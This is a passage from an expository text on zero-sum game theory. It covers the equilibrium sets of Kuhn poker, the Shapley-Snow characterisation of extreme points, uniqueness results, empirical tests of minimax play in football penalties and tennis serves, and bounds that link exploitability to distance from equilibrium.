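The condition c = 3a makes the second player indifferent between calling and folding with the queen. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so the two have the same expected payoff when a bet is three times as likely to come from a king as from a jack. Similarly, the condition on b makes the second player indifferent between bluffing and passing with the jack.

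### Two styles with the same guarantee

Since c can't be more than 1, a ranges from 0 to 1/3. The first player's equilibrium strategies (a, b, c) form a line segment.

| | Bluffs with the jack (a) | Calls with the queen (b) | Bets the king (c) | Share of deals with a first bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive end | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive end | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/9 |

In the most passive equilibrium strategy, the first player never opens the betting and, when holding the king, waits for the opponent to bet, which Kuhn calls underbidding. In the most aggressive one, the first player always bets the king and sometimes bluffs. Both have zero exploitability, so an opponent gains nothing by knowing which one the first player is using.

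A player can't pick each number separately from a different equilibrium strategy. Suppose the first player bets the king every time, as at the aggressive end, but plays the other two cards as at the passive end, so that (a, b, c) = (0, 1/3, 1). A bet now always means a king, so the second player folds every queen. A pass means that the first player doesn't have the king, so the second player bluffs with every jack, and the queen calls only a third of the time. With q = 0 and j = 1 the first player's payoff is

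−1/18 + [(−1/3)(1) + (2/3)(−1)] / 6 = −1/18 − 1/6 = −2/9

The exploitability is 1/6 of a chip per deal, so the loss is four times as large as at equilibrium. Mixing the two styles is safe if the player tosses a coin before the deal and then uses the chosen style for all three cards. This gives (1/6, 1/2, 1/2), the midpoint of the segment.

Every strategy on the segment earns exactly −1/18 against any q and j. The strategies earn different amounts only against an opponent who makes one of the mistakes that Kuhn removed. The table lists how much the first player gains per deal if the second player always makes a given mistake:

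| Second player's mistake | Gain at the passive end | Gain at the aggressive end |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the jack | 0 | 1/6 |
| Folds the king to a bet | 0 | 1/6 |
| Bets the queen after a pass | 1/6 | 0 |
| Passes with the king after a pass | 1/18 | 1/9 |

The choice of equilibrium strategy also affects what the first player can learn about the opponent. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) had a program play as first player against opponents with fixed values of q and j. The program estimated q and j in the early hands, then switched to a best reply. They compared several equilibrium strategies for the learning phase in matches of 200 hands, and strategies with larger c led to higher total winnings. Those with c above 0.7 had this advantage against all six opponents tested. A likely reason is that when c is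 0 the first player never bets, and so never sees whether the opponent would call with a queen.

Once q and j are known, the first player should bluff with the jack if q is below 1/3, call with the queen if j is above 1/3, and bet the king if q is larger than j. The three boundaries divide the square of (q, j) pairs into six regions, which all meet at the equilibrium point (1/3, 1/3). When the opponent is close to equilibrium, a small error in estimating q and j can therefore lead to the wrong reply, but that reply loses little compared with the best one.

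Researchers who use Kuhn's game as a test also have to pick one equilibrium strategy as a standard opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, uses a = 1/3.

### Different mixes that play identically

Without the removed moves, the first player has 8 pure strategies and the second player has 4, since each remaining decision is a yes or a no. The payoff matrix, with every entry multiplied by 6 to avoid fractions, is:

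| a | b | c | q = 0, j = 0 | q = 1, j = 0 | q = 0, j = 1 | q = 1, j = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Many different mixes of these rows give the same a, b and c. Two of Kuhn's equilibrium strategies are:

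- row (0, 0, 0) with probability 1/3, row (0, 1, 1) with probability 1/2 and row (1, 0, 0) with probability 1/6
- row (0, 0, 1) with probability 1/3, row (0, 1, 0) with probability 1/2 and row (1, 0, 1) with probability 1/6

Both strategies bluff with the jack 1/6 of the time, call with the queen half the time and bet the king half the time. They have no row in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, yet no opponent could tell them apart. A player holds only one card per deal, so it doesn't matter whether the plan that bluffs with the jack also calls with the queen.

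Kuhn found that the first player's equilibrium mixes form a five-dimensional set with 12 corners, while the behaviour they produce forms only a one-dimensional segment. The second player's equilibrium mixes also form a segment, but they all produce the same behaviour, q = j = 1/3. One end of that segment uses the first three columns with probability 1/3 each, and the other uses the first column with probability 2/3 and the last with probability 1/3. Measuring the distance between two strategies therefore requires choosing whether to compare distributions over plans or probabilities of individual moves.

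### Why the equilibrium sets are polytopes

The row player's set of equilibrium strategies, X*, contains every list of probabilities x that satisfies xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row, adds up to 1, and earns at least v against every column. These are finitely many linear conditions, and each probability lies between 0 and 1, so X* is a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. The column player's set, Y*, is also a convex polytope. Every strategy in either set is a weighted average of that set's corners, or extreme points, which are the points that do not lie midway between two other points of the set.

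Each side of X* has one of two causes. The player may have reached probability zero on some row, or some column that was paying more than v may have come down to v. Shapley (1951), in *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, works through an example with value 3/2:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
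| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here X* is a quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/10, 0, 3/10, 6/10). With the corners taken in this order, the probabilities of row 4, row 1 and row 2 are zero on the first, second and third sides respectively. On the fourth side, from the last corner back to the first, the row player's payoff against column 4 is exactly 3/2. Beyond that side the payoff is lower, so the strategy no longer guarantees the value. Y* is the segment from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to (0, 3/4, 1/4, 0).

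Lloyd Shapley and Roger Snow found in 1950 how to compute the corners. Raghavan states their theorem for games whose value isn't zero, which is no real restriction because adding a constant to the payoffs changes the value. Equilibrium strategies x and y are both extreme points exactly when the matrix has a square block B with these properties:

- B is nonsingular, meaning that its determinant isn't zero.
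- x and y use only the rows and columns of B.
- x earns exactly v against every column of B, and every row of B earns exactly v against y.

In Kuhn's game, the first player's most aggressive equilibrium strategy mixes only two rows, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Against the first and last columns, the first row earns −1 and 1, and the second earns 1 and −3. The determinant of this 2 × 2 matrix is (−1)(−3) − (1)(1) = 2. Let x be the probability of the first row. The payoffs against the two columns are equal when 1 − 2x = 4x − 3, so x = 2/3 and the payoff is −1/3. Dividing by the six equally likely deals gives the value of the game, −1/18.

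To see why an extreme point must come from such a block, take an extreme x and the columns that pay exactly v against it. Suppose the rows x uses were linearly dependent on those columns, so that some weights π on the rows, not all zero, gave a total of 0 in each column. Averaging these totals using the probabilities in an equilibrium strategy y of the other player gives v times the sum of the weights, so the weights add up to 0. Adding a small multiple of π to x, or subtracting it, would then give two strategies that still earn v on those columns and more than v on the others. Both would be equilibrium strategies with x midway between them, so x would not be extreme. The rows that x uses are therefore independent, and so are the columns that y uses, and some nonsingular square block contains them all.

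For the other direction, suppose x comes from a nonsingular block B and lies midway between two equilibrium strategies. Both strategies earn at least v on each column of B, and their average earns exactly v, so both earn exactly v. Their difference earns 0 on every column of B. Since B is nonsingular, the two strategies must be the same, so x is a corner. A matrix has finitely many square blocks, so each player's set of equilibrium strategies has finitely many corners.

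### Which actions equilibrium strategies use

An action is essential if some equilibrium strategy uses it with positive probability. An essential column pays exactly v against every strategy in X*, because every strategy in X* forms an equilibrium with every strategy in Y*. Conversely, every column that is not essential pays more than v against at least one strategy in X*. This property is called strict complementarity.

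To prove this, Raghavan subtracts v from every payoff, so that the value is 0, and picks a column. He then looks for non-negative weights on the columns, with weight 1 on the chosen one, such that no row earns more than 0. If these weights exist, dividing them by their sum gives an equilibrium strategy that uses the chosen column. If they don't, Farkas's lemma gives non-negative weights on the rows that earn at least 0 against every column and more than 0 against the chosen one. Dividing those by their sum gives an equilibrium strategy of the row player that earns more than the value against the chosen column.

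An equilibrium strategy may omit actions that would do equally well. In Kuhn's game, the first player's most passive equilibrium strategy never bets, although betting the king would earn the same against q = j = 1/3. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, points out that such an equilibrium can't be the only one, because by strict complementarity another equilibrium strategy uses the omitted action.

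The numbers of essential actions also determine the dimensions of the equilibrium sets. Let e₁ and e₂ be the numbers of essential rows and columns, and let r be the rank of the matrix formed by them, which is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. If the value isn't zero, then

dim X* = e₁ − r and dim Y* = e₂ − r

If the value is zero, both dimensions are smaller by one. In both cases e₁ − dim X* = e₂ − dim Y*. Raghavan credits this relation to two independent papers from 1950, one by Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley and the other by Gale and Sherman.

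The proof starts from a strategy in X* that uses every essential row and earns more than v against every column that isn't essential. Strict complementarity guarantees that such a strategy exists. A small enough change to the probabilities of the essential rows keeps them positive and keeps those payoffs above v. The only remaining conditions are that the payoff against each essential column stays equal to v and that the probabilities add up to 1. The payoff conditions give r independent equations on e₁ probabilities. The sum condition follows from them if v isn't zero, and is an extra independent equation if v = 0.

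All eight rows and all four columns in Kuhn's reduced game are essential. The last column equals the second plus the third minus the first, and the rank is 3. The sets of equilibrium strategies therefore have dimension 8 − 3 = 5 for the row player and 4 − 3 = 1 for the column player, as Kuhn found. Shapley's example has 4 essential rows, 3 essential columns and rank 2, so the sets are a two-dimensional quadrilateral and a one-dimensional segment.

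If both players have only one equilibrium strategy, both dimensions are zero, and so e₁ = e₂. The two players then mix over the same number of actions, as in the card-guessing game. Koolen (2015), in *Bimatrix Games*, argues that every two-player zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium with this property, but the argument first discards the actions that neither player is using. A game in Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, is a counterexample:

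| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player always chooses column 3 at equilibrium, and the value is 1/4. The row player can choose row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Outside that range, column 1 or column 2 would give the row player less than 1/4. So the row player always uses two actions and the column player always uses one. Moon gives a general method for constructing games like this by taking any game and adding a column with the same payoff in every row, less than the original game's value.

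A game is completely mixed if every equilibrium strategy of both players uses every action. Raghavan shows that the matrix must then be square and the equilibrium unique. Suppose the column player had two extreme equilibrium strategies. The row player uses every row, so every row earns exactly v against both strategies. The difference between them therefore earns 0 in every row, which means the columns are linearly dependent. But an extreme strategy that uses every column requires a nonsingular block containing all of them, so the columns must be independent. The value of a completely mixed game is the determinant divided by the sum of the cofactors, which are the signed determinants left after deleting one row and one column. For the card-guessing game with only plans (b), (c) and (d), the determinant is 9 and the cofactors add up to 5, so the value is again 9/5.

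### Why most payoff matrices have one equilibrium

Kuhn ended his paper by remarking that his game has many solutions even though games with a unique solution are dense among all games, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can turn any game into one with a single equilibrium. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) had proved this density result the year before in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*.

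Their proof uses determinants. Suppose the column player has two different equilibrium strategies. We keep only the essential rows and columns of the payoff matrix and add a row of 1s underneath. The difference between the two strategies gives 0 on every row of payoffs, and also on the row of 1s because each strategy adds up to 1. So all the largest square blocks of the enlarged matrix have determinant zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs and is zero only on a thin set. Random payoffs almost never fall in that set, just as a random point in a plane almost never lies on a given curve. There are only finitely many such blocks, so a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a single equilibrium with probability 1.

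A game with a unique equilibrium also still has a unique equilibrium after small enough changes to the payoffs. Abe and colleagues derive this from the facts that, at a unique equilibrium, unused actions do strictly worse and the equations for the used actions have a nonzero determinant. *Most of the two-person zero-sum games have unique solution* (Kenderov and Ribarska, 1988) extends the result to many games with infinitely many strategies, where "most" means all except a topologically small set.

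### Why structured games are different

The rules of poker tie the payoffs together, so they are far from random. Changing the bet size changes many entries of Kuhn's matrix at once, but the last column still equals the second plus the third minus the first, because the second player's two decisions never come up in the same deal. The second player therefore has several equilibrium mixes at each of the bet sizes below, although these mixes may all lead to identical play.

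Kuhn also varied the bet to see what happens to behaviour. If the ante is one chip and the bet is r chips, the first player's payoff per deal is

[a(2 − r) − br + q(rc − (2 + r)a) + j((2 + r)b − (2 − r) − rc)] / 6

and the equilibria are:

| Size of the bet | First player (a, b, c) | Second player (q, j) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 chip | (1/5, 4/5, 1) | (3/5, 1/5) | −1/60 |
| 1 chip | from (0, 1/3, 0) to (1/3, 2/3, 1) | (1/3, 1/3) | −1/18 |
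| 3/2 chips | (0, 1/7, 0) | q from 1/7 to 3/7, j = 3/7 | −1/28 |

The first player has a range of choices only if the bet exactly equals the ante. With any smaller bet, always betting the king is strictly better, and with a larger one (up to twice the ante), passing with it is strictly better. Random payoffs would almost never produce this coincidence, but people often create it when they choose payoffs because they like round numbers.

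The second player's range, by contrast, exists for every bet between one and two antes. The first player never opens the betting in these games, so the second player never has to decide whether to call with the queen. Any q works if it is high enough to deter bluffs with the jack and low enough that betting the king is no better than checking. Almost every payoff matrix has a unique equilibrium, but the same need not be true of almost every bet size, because the matrices that come from Kuhn's rules form a measure-zero subset of all 8 × 4 matrices and can lie entirely inside the exceptional set.

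A game's structure can also guarantee a unique equilibrium. A game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and swapping the players' actions changes the sign of the payoff. Its value is then zero, and both players have the same equilibrium strategies. A tournament game is a symmetric game in which one of any two different actions beats the other, with payoffs of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Brandl reports that Fisher and Ryan proved in 1992 that every tournament game has a unique equilibrium, and that Laffond and colleagues extended this in 1997 to symmetric games in which the payoffs between different actions are all odd integers.

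The dimension formula gives a short proof. Let e be the number of essential actions. The payoff matrix restricted to these actions has zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else. Whether a determinant is odd or even depends only on which entries are odd, so we can replace every odd entry by 1. The resulting matrix has determinant ±(e − 1), so if e is even, the original determinant is odd and therefore nonzero. But some equilibrium strategy uses all the essential actions and gives each of them an expected payoff of 0, which is impossible if the determinant is nonzero. Therefore e is odd. Deleting one action leaves a block of even size with an odd determinant, so the rank is e − 1. The value is zero, so the equilibrium set has dimension e − 1 − (e − 1) = 0, and there is only one equilibrium strategy.

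This also shows that the players use an odd number of actions. Brandl proves that this holds in any symmetric zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium. In a random game of this kind with n actions, each set with an odd number of actions has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the set that the players use. The proof assumes that the random game almost surely has a unique equilibrium, and that its distribution stays the same if all payoffs between one group of actions and the remaining actions change sign. With three actions, for example, one action beats both others in three quarters of tournament games, and in the remaining quarter the actions beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

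## Penalty kicks: what a wrong mix costs and who gains from it

The card games above have payoffs fixed by their rules. For football penalties, researchers have to estimate the payoffs from real matches, but they can then compare the equilibrium with what professionals do and work out how much a player loses by using the wrong mix.

*Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) uses data on 1,417 penalties taken between 1995 and 2000, mostly in the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. The ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for a goalkeeper to see its direction and then dive, so the two players in effect choose at the same time. Kickers strike the ball with the inside of the foot, which makes one side easier. For a right-footed player, this natural side is the goalkeeper's right. Palacios-Huerta counted the 7.5% of kicks that went down the middle as natural,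 because players told him they find the middle and their natural side equally easy. The table shows the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's non-natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the non-natural side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

The kicker wants a goal and the goalkeeper wants none, so their chances of success always add up to 100%.

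### The kicker's tent

Let p be the probability that the kicker shoots to the non-natural side. The kicker scores

- 92.91 − 34.61p percent of the time if the goalkeeper always dives to the non-natural side
- 69.92 + 25.05p percent of the time if the goalkeeper always dives to the natural side

The kicker can guarantee only the lower of the two. This guarantee is 69.92% for a kicker who always shoots to the natural side (p = 0), and it rises by 0.25 percentage points for each percentage point of probability moved to the other side. It peaks at 79.57%, the value of the game, where the two lines cross at p* = 22.99/59.66, or 38.5%. Beyond that it falls by 0.35 points for each point of probability, to 58.30% for a kicker who always shoots to the other side.

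A goalkeeper who dives to the non-natural side with probability q concedes on at most the larger of 94.97 − 36.67q and 69.92 + 22.99q percent of kicks. This maximum is smallest at q* = 25.05/59.66, or 42.0%, where it is again 79.57%.

Any 2×2 game without a pure equilibrium works like this. Write the row player's payoffs as a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and suppose that a and d are each smaller than both b and c, as they are here. (If they are larger, swap the columns.) With D = b + c − a − d,

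p* = (c − d)/D, q* = (b − d)/D, v = (bc − ad)/D

and the exploitability of the row player's mix p is

- (b − d)(p* − p) if p is below p*
- (c − a)(p − p*) if p is above p*

With two actions, |p − p*| is the total variation distance from equilibrium, so exploitability is this distance multiplied by a slope. For the row player, the slope is the difference between their two payoffs in the column the opponent would pick in reply. For the column player, the slopes are c − d above q* and b − a below it. In larger games, the slope also depends on which actions gain and lose probability, but the distance still limits exploitability.

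| Strategy | Probability of the non-natural side | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickers, as observed | 39.98% | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| Kicker who mixes evenly | 50% | 0.115 | 3.97 |
| Goalkeepers, as observed | 42.31% | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Goalkeeper who mixes evenly | 50% | 0.080 | 1.84 |

A goalkeeper who knew the kickers' observed mix and always dived to the non-natural side would prevent one extra goal in 200 penalties. Against a kicker who kicks to each side equally often, the same strategy would prevent one in 25. Most of the players in the data faced no more than 15 to 20 penalties in a season.

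The equilibrium mix is itself an estimate, so the kickers may be closer to equilibrium than the table suggests, or further away. The 58.30% scoring rate comes from only about 230 kicks, those to the non-natural side with the goalkeeper diving the same way. Its standard error is therefore more than three percentage points, and an error of that size alone would move p* by about two points, which is more than the 1.4 points between p* and the kickers' observed mix.

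### Whose incentive it is

Suppose the goalkeeper plays the equilibrium mix. A kick to the non-natural side then scores 0.42 × 58.30 + 0.58 × 94.97 = 79.6% of the time, and a kick to the natural side scores 0.42 × 92.91 + 0.58 × 69.92 = 79.6% of the time. As in matching pennies, every mix does equally well against an opponent at equilibrium, so a kicker who mixes evenly or always shoots to the same side would score as often as one who plays the equilibrium mix.

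The scoring rate for any pair of mixes is

79.57 − 59.66(p − p*)(q − q*)

If the goalkeeper plays q*, the scoring probability doesn't depend on p. Otherwise, the effect of changing p is proportional to the goalkeeper's distance from q* and doesn't depend on the kicker's own distance from equilibrium. So each player's distance from equilibrium creates an incentive for the other.

Getting better at shooting to one side can therefore mean that a kicker should use that side less. Suppose a kicker practises shots to the non-natural side until they always score when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, up from 94.97% of the time. The value rises to 80.6%, but the kicker should now shoot to that side 35.5% of the time instead of 38.5%. The goalkeeper now loses more by diving the wrong way on those kicks, so fewer of them are enough to keep the goalkeeper indifferent between the two sides. The goalkeeper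 dives to the kicker's non-natural side more often, 46.5% of the time instead of 42.0%.

### What holds a player to the mix

An old objection to mixed equilibria is that a player has no reason to choose the equilibrium probabilities if every mix earns the same against an opponent at equilibrium. The prediction that players will choose them then seems to have no support. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested how well poker professionals played against a computer. If the computer had always played its equilibrium mix, the humans would have had no reason to play well. For this reason, after 15 rounds the program began to predict each person's next move from the previous ones, and gave increasing weight to exploiting its predictions.

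One reply is that only the equilibrium mix guarantees the kicker the value, whatever the goalkeeper does. Palacios-Huerta reads the penalty data this way. This is a good reason for caution, but it matters less to a kicker who is certain that the goalkeeper is playing the equilibrium mix. A kicker who knows that the goalkeeper dives to one side more often than at equilibrium can do better by giving up the guarantee.

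Robert Aumann suggested that a mixed strategy need not describe anything a player does. The kicker may just decide where to shoot, and the 38.5% is the goalkeeper's belief about that decision. At equilibrium, each player's beliefs about the other make his own possible choices equally good, and neither has to choose with any particular probabilities. On this reading, the theory predicts how often kickers shoot each way only if beliefs also match the facts. There is some reason to expect this in professional football, because players see each other's penalties on television and, Palacios-Huerta reports, keep written records of their opponents' habits.

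John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the frequencies can also arise when no one randomises and no one is indifferent. In Harsanyi's account, each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and only that player knows by how much. Suppose that on any given day the kicker's chance of scoring on the non-natural side is up to one percentage point above or below average, wherever the goalkeeper dives, with every amount in that range equally likely. Let the goalkeeper's chance of a save when diving to that side vary in the same way. In the equilibrium of this new game:

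- The kicker shoots to the non-natural side on days when the chance there is at least 0.23 points above average, which happens 38.3% of the time.
- The goalkeeper dives there on days when the chance of a save is at least 0.15 points above average, which happens 42.4% of the time.

Each player almost always has a strict preference, but an observer who can't see the daily variation would conclude that both are mixing. If the range of that variation shrinks to a tenth of a point, the frequencies become 38.5% and 42.0%, which match the original equilibrium to one decimal place. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games the frequencies approach the equilibrium as the variation shrinks. This explains why players might use the equilibrium frequencies, but only if they already respond correctly to differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

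### Card games in the laboratory

Equilibrium play has two testable consequences. A player's success rate should be the same for every action the player uses, and the player's choices should be independent from one round to the next, so that an opponent can't predict them. Comparing a kicker's success rates tests the goalkeepers' mix, because that mix is what makes those rates equal.

Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment is the best-known laboratory test. Two players each show an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, both players show the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, and the first player wins 40% of the time. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, for five cents a round.

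In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders tested O'Neill's data and found that 10 of the 50 players had significantly different success rates with the joker and the other cards. Chance alone would produce two or three such players. Fifteen players failed the test of independence, and 13 of them switched between joker and non-joker too often. In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) had already found that several players' choices depended on their opponents' past moves, and that play did not get closer to equilibrium with experience.

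Some players missed large gains. In one pair, the second player showed the joker 72% of the time, so the first player could have won 72% of rounds by always showing the joker. Instead, the first player showed it in only a third of rounds, winning 83% of those and 42% of all rounds. The second player's mix had an exploitability of 32 percentage points, but it barely reduced how often they won.

People may need more practice than an experiment allows to learn equilibrium play. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional footballers played very close to equilibrium in a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick, while college students did not. But Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, re-examined the data and found that the professionals changed their mixes during the experiment, which is inconsistent with equilibrium play.

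Levitt and colleagues tried to replicate the result with students, bridge and poker professionals, and 32 people, nearly all professional players, from three football clubs in the United States. The games were O'Neill's and a 2×2 game in which each player should choose one action two thirds of the time. None of the groups came close to equilibrium. The poker professionals did no better than the students, even against a computer that they knew would exploit their mistakes. When questioned afterwards, none of the footballers said unprompted that the game reminded them of penalties. The evidence that people carry a skill at mixing from one game to another is therefore weak.

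### Penalties and tennis serves

Professionals look much better in their own sports. Palacios-Huerta tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. Three of the 42 had significantly different success rates on the two sides, and chance alone would produce about two. Two failed the test of independence, which counts how often a player switches sides.

*Game Plan* (2020), a survey of uses of AI in football, includes a similar analysis of 12,399 penalties from 2011 to 2017. It finds that the observed mixes form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.4 percentage points. In the 2003 data, goalkeepers could gain more by deviating than kickers could, up to 0.5 points.

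Both analyses average over many kickers and goalkeepers. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reports that an earlier study of 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues found that payoffs differ between kickers, so each kicker should have a different mix. Average behaviour can match an average equilibrium even if individual players make mistakes. The 2×2 game also leaves out the height of the shot. *Stop Guessing* (2025) cites several studies that recommend aiming high, ideally near the top corners, but notes that many kicks in shootouts are still low. If those studies are right, kickers are not equalising their success rates across all their options.

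In tennis, the same two players face each other for hours. Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten long matches between top male players and split them into 40 groups by server and side of the court. The server chooses left or right, and the receiver guesses which. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right, and the difference was significant in only one of the 40 groups. But like the people in O'Neill's experiment, the servers switched direction too often for their choices to be random.

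### What a test can detect

A test that finds no difference in success rates is informative only if it would have found one when the players were mixing badly. Walker and Wooders checked this with an invented example in which the receiver should guess left two thirds of the time. If every receiver guessed left only half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points on one side and 61% on the other, and the test would reject equilibrium with probability 0.58. So it could easily miss a mistake that could give the server an extra 3.5 points in every 100.

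For penalties, Palacios-Huerta reported a 0.70 probability of rejecting equilibrium if goalkeepers dived each way equally often. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rates in the first table. Against such goalkeepers, kickers would score 76.6% of the time on one side and 81.4% on the other, a gap of 4.8 points. For a single kicker with 40 penalties, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points. For Palacios-Huerta's joint test, which combines 808 kicks by 22 kickers, the usual approximation gives only about a 0.11 probability of detecting the gap. (For the tennis example, the same approximation gives 0.59, close to the simulated 0.58.) Even a single comparison that pooled all the kicks would need roughly 2,300 to detect the gap 80% of the time. The penalty data therefore can't rule out that goalkeepers concede almost two more goals per 100 penalties than necessary against kickers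 who notice how they dive.

Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, with 465,262 serves from about 3,000 professional matches recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. For men, they found no sign of unequal win rates on first or second serves. On women's first serves, the server's win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver ranked in the top half of the sample, but clearly weren't when she ranked in the bottom half. Both men and women switched direction too often. A woman who serves equally often to each side overall would follow a serve to the right with another to the right only about 34% of the time, and a man 42% of the time.

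In simulations with 7,000 groups of 30 serves, the test had a 0.85 probability of detecting receivers who guessed left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. The server could gain only 0.35 points per 100 from this mistake. But in the simulations, every receiver erred in the same direction. If half leaned left and half leaned right, their effects on the test would largely cancel, and much larger mistakes could go undetected.

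Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, come to the opposite conclusion about the top male players. They add serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option, and let a server's chances depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves. With these changes, they reject equal win rates for most of the top players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They also note that the scoring system magnifies small advantages. Raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games won from 50% to 62.3%.

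Anderson and colleagues estimate that by always choosing the best direction for the situation, Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Magnification can't account for all of this gain. If all points were alike, it would correspond to winning about 71% of points instead of 59%, a very large deviation gain for a game in which the receiver is trying to guess the serve. The estimate assumes that Djokovic's behaviour stays the same, and they don't recommend the strategy, because it is predictable and a receiver would eventually adapt. They also calculate mixed strategies that are harder to detect, and find that these would still raise servers' chances significantly. The most common mistake they identify is that servers misjudge their chances in each direction, though they choose almost optimally given what they seem to think those chances are.

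## A game with very unequal stakes: how distance bounds the gain from deviating

In the penalty game, exploitability rises by 23 to 37 percentage points per unit of distance from equilibrium, depending on which player deviates and in which direction. The rates are similar because every penalty is worth one goal. When some outcomes are worth much more than others, the rates can differ greatly, and a strategy can be almost as far from equilibrium as possible and still lose very little.

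Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a small game. (Their row player minimises, so the roles below are the other way round.) Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. If the numbers match, the column player pays the row player 1 cent, 2 cents or 1 dollar. Otherwise nobody pays anything. In dollars, the payoff matrix is:

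| | Column player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 2 | Column player chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Row player chooses 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Row player chooses 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose 1 with probability 100/151, 2 with probability 50/151 and 3 with probability 1/151, or about 0.662, 0.331 and 0.007. Each number's probability times its stake is 1/151 of a dollar, about two thirds of a cent, so every choice has the same expected payoff against this mix, and the value of the game is this amount.

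Now suppose that a player always chooses 3. The distance from equilibrium is 150/151, or about 0.99, for either player. A row player who does this earns nothing once the column player stops choosing 3, and so loses only the value, 1/151. A column player who does this pays a dollar every round once the row player notices. That is 150/151 more than the value, a loss 150 times as large as the row player's.

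If the row player always chooses 3 and the column player always chooses 1, the duality gap is 1 cent. The row player could gain a cent by switching to 1, and the column player can't gain because they already pay nothing. Yet the row player is 0.99 away from equilibrium and the column player is 0.34 away.

### A short distance guarantees a small gain

Let R be the difference between the largest and the smallest payoff in the matrix. In any finite constant-sum game,

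duality gap ≤ R × (distance of x from X* + distance of y from Y*)

To prove this, let x* be the strategy in X* nearest to x, at distance d. Moving probability d between rows turns x* into x and changes the payoff against any fixed column by at most dR. Since x* earns at least v against every column, x earns at least v − dR, so its exploitability is at most dR. The same argument applies to the column player, and the duality gap is the sum of the two exploitabilities.

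The constant R can't be any smaller in general. In matching pennies, R is 2 and the gap is always twice the summed distance. In the game above, R is 1, and a column player who always chooses 3 reaches the bound.

The bound is useful even when nobody knows the equilibrium. If a program rounds the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy before storing it, and the rounding moves at most a thousandth of the total probability, the stored strategy loses at most a thousandth of R in any game.

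The bound also implies that a strategy with a large exploitability is far from equilibrium. In O'Neill's card game, the second player who showed the joker 72% of the time had an exploitability of 32 percentage points. R is 100 percentage points in a win-lose game, so that player's mix must have been at least 0.32 away from equilibrium.

### A small gain limits the distance

The reverse inequality needs more work, because the row player who always chooses 3 shows that a small gain doesn't always mean a short distance. But in each finite game there is a limit to how misleading a small gain can be. For some κ greater than zero,

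duality gap ≥ κ × (distance of x from X* + distance of y from Y*)

The constant κ depends on the game but not on the strategies. The usual proof relies on Alan Hoffman's 1952 lemma that a point's distance from the set of solutions to a list of linear inequalities is at most a constant times the largest amount by which the point violates any of them. A mixed strategy x is in X* if it earns at least v against every column, and the largest violation of these conditions is the exploitability of x. The distance from X* is therefore at most a constant times the exploitability.

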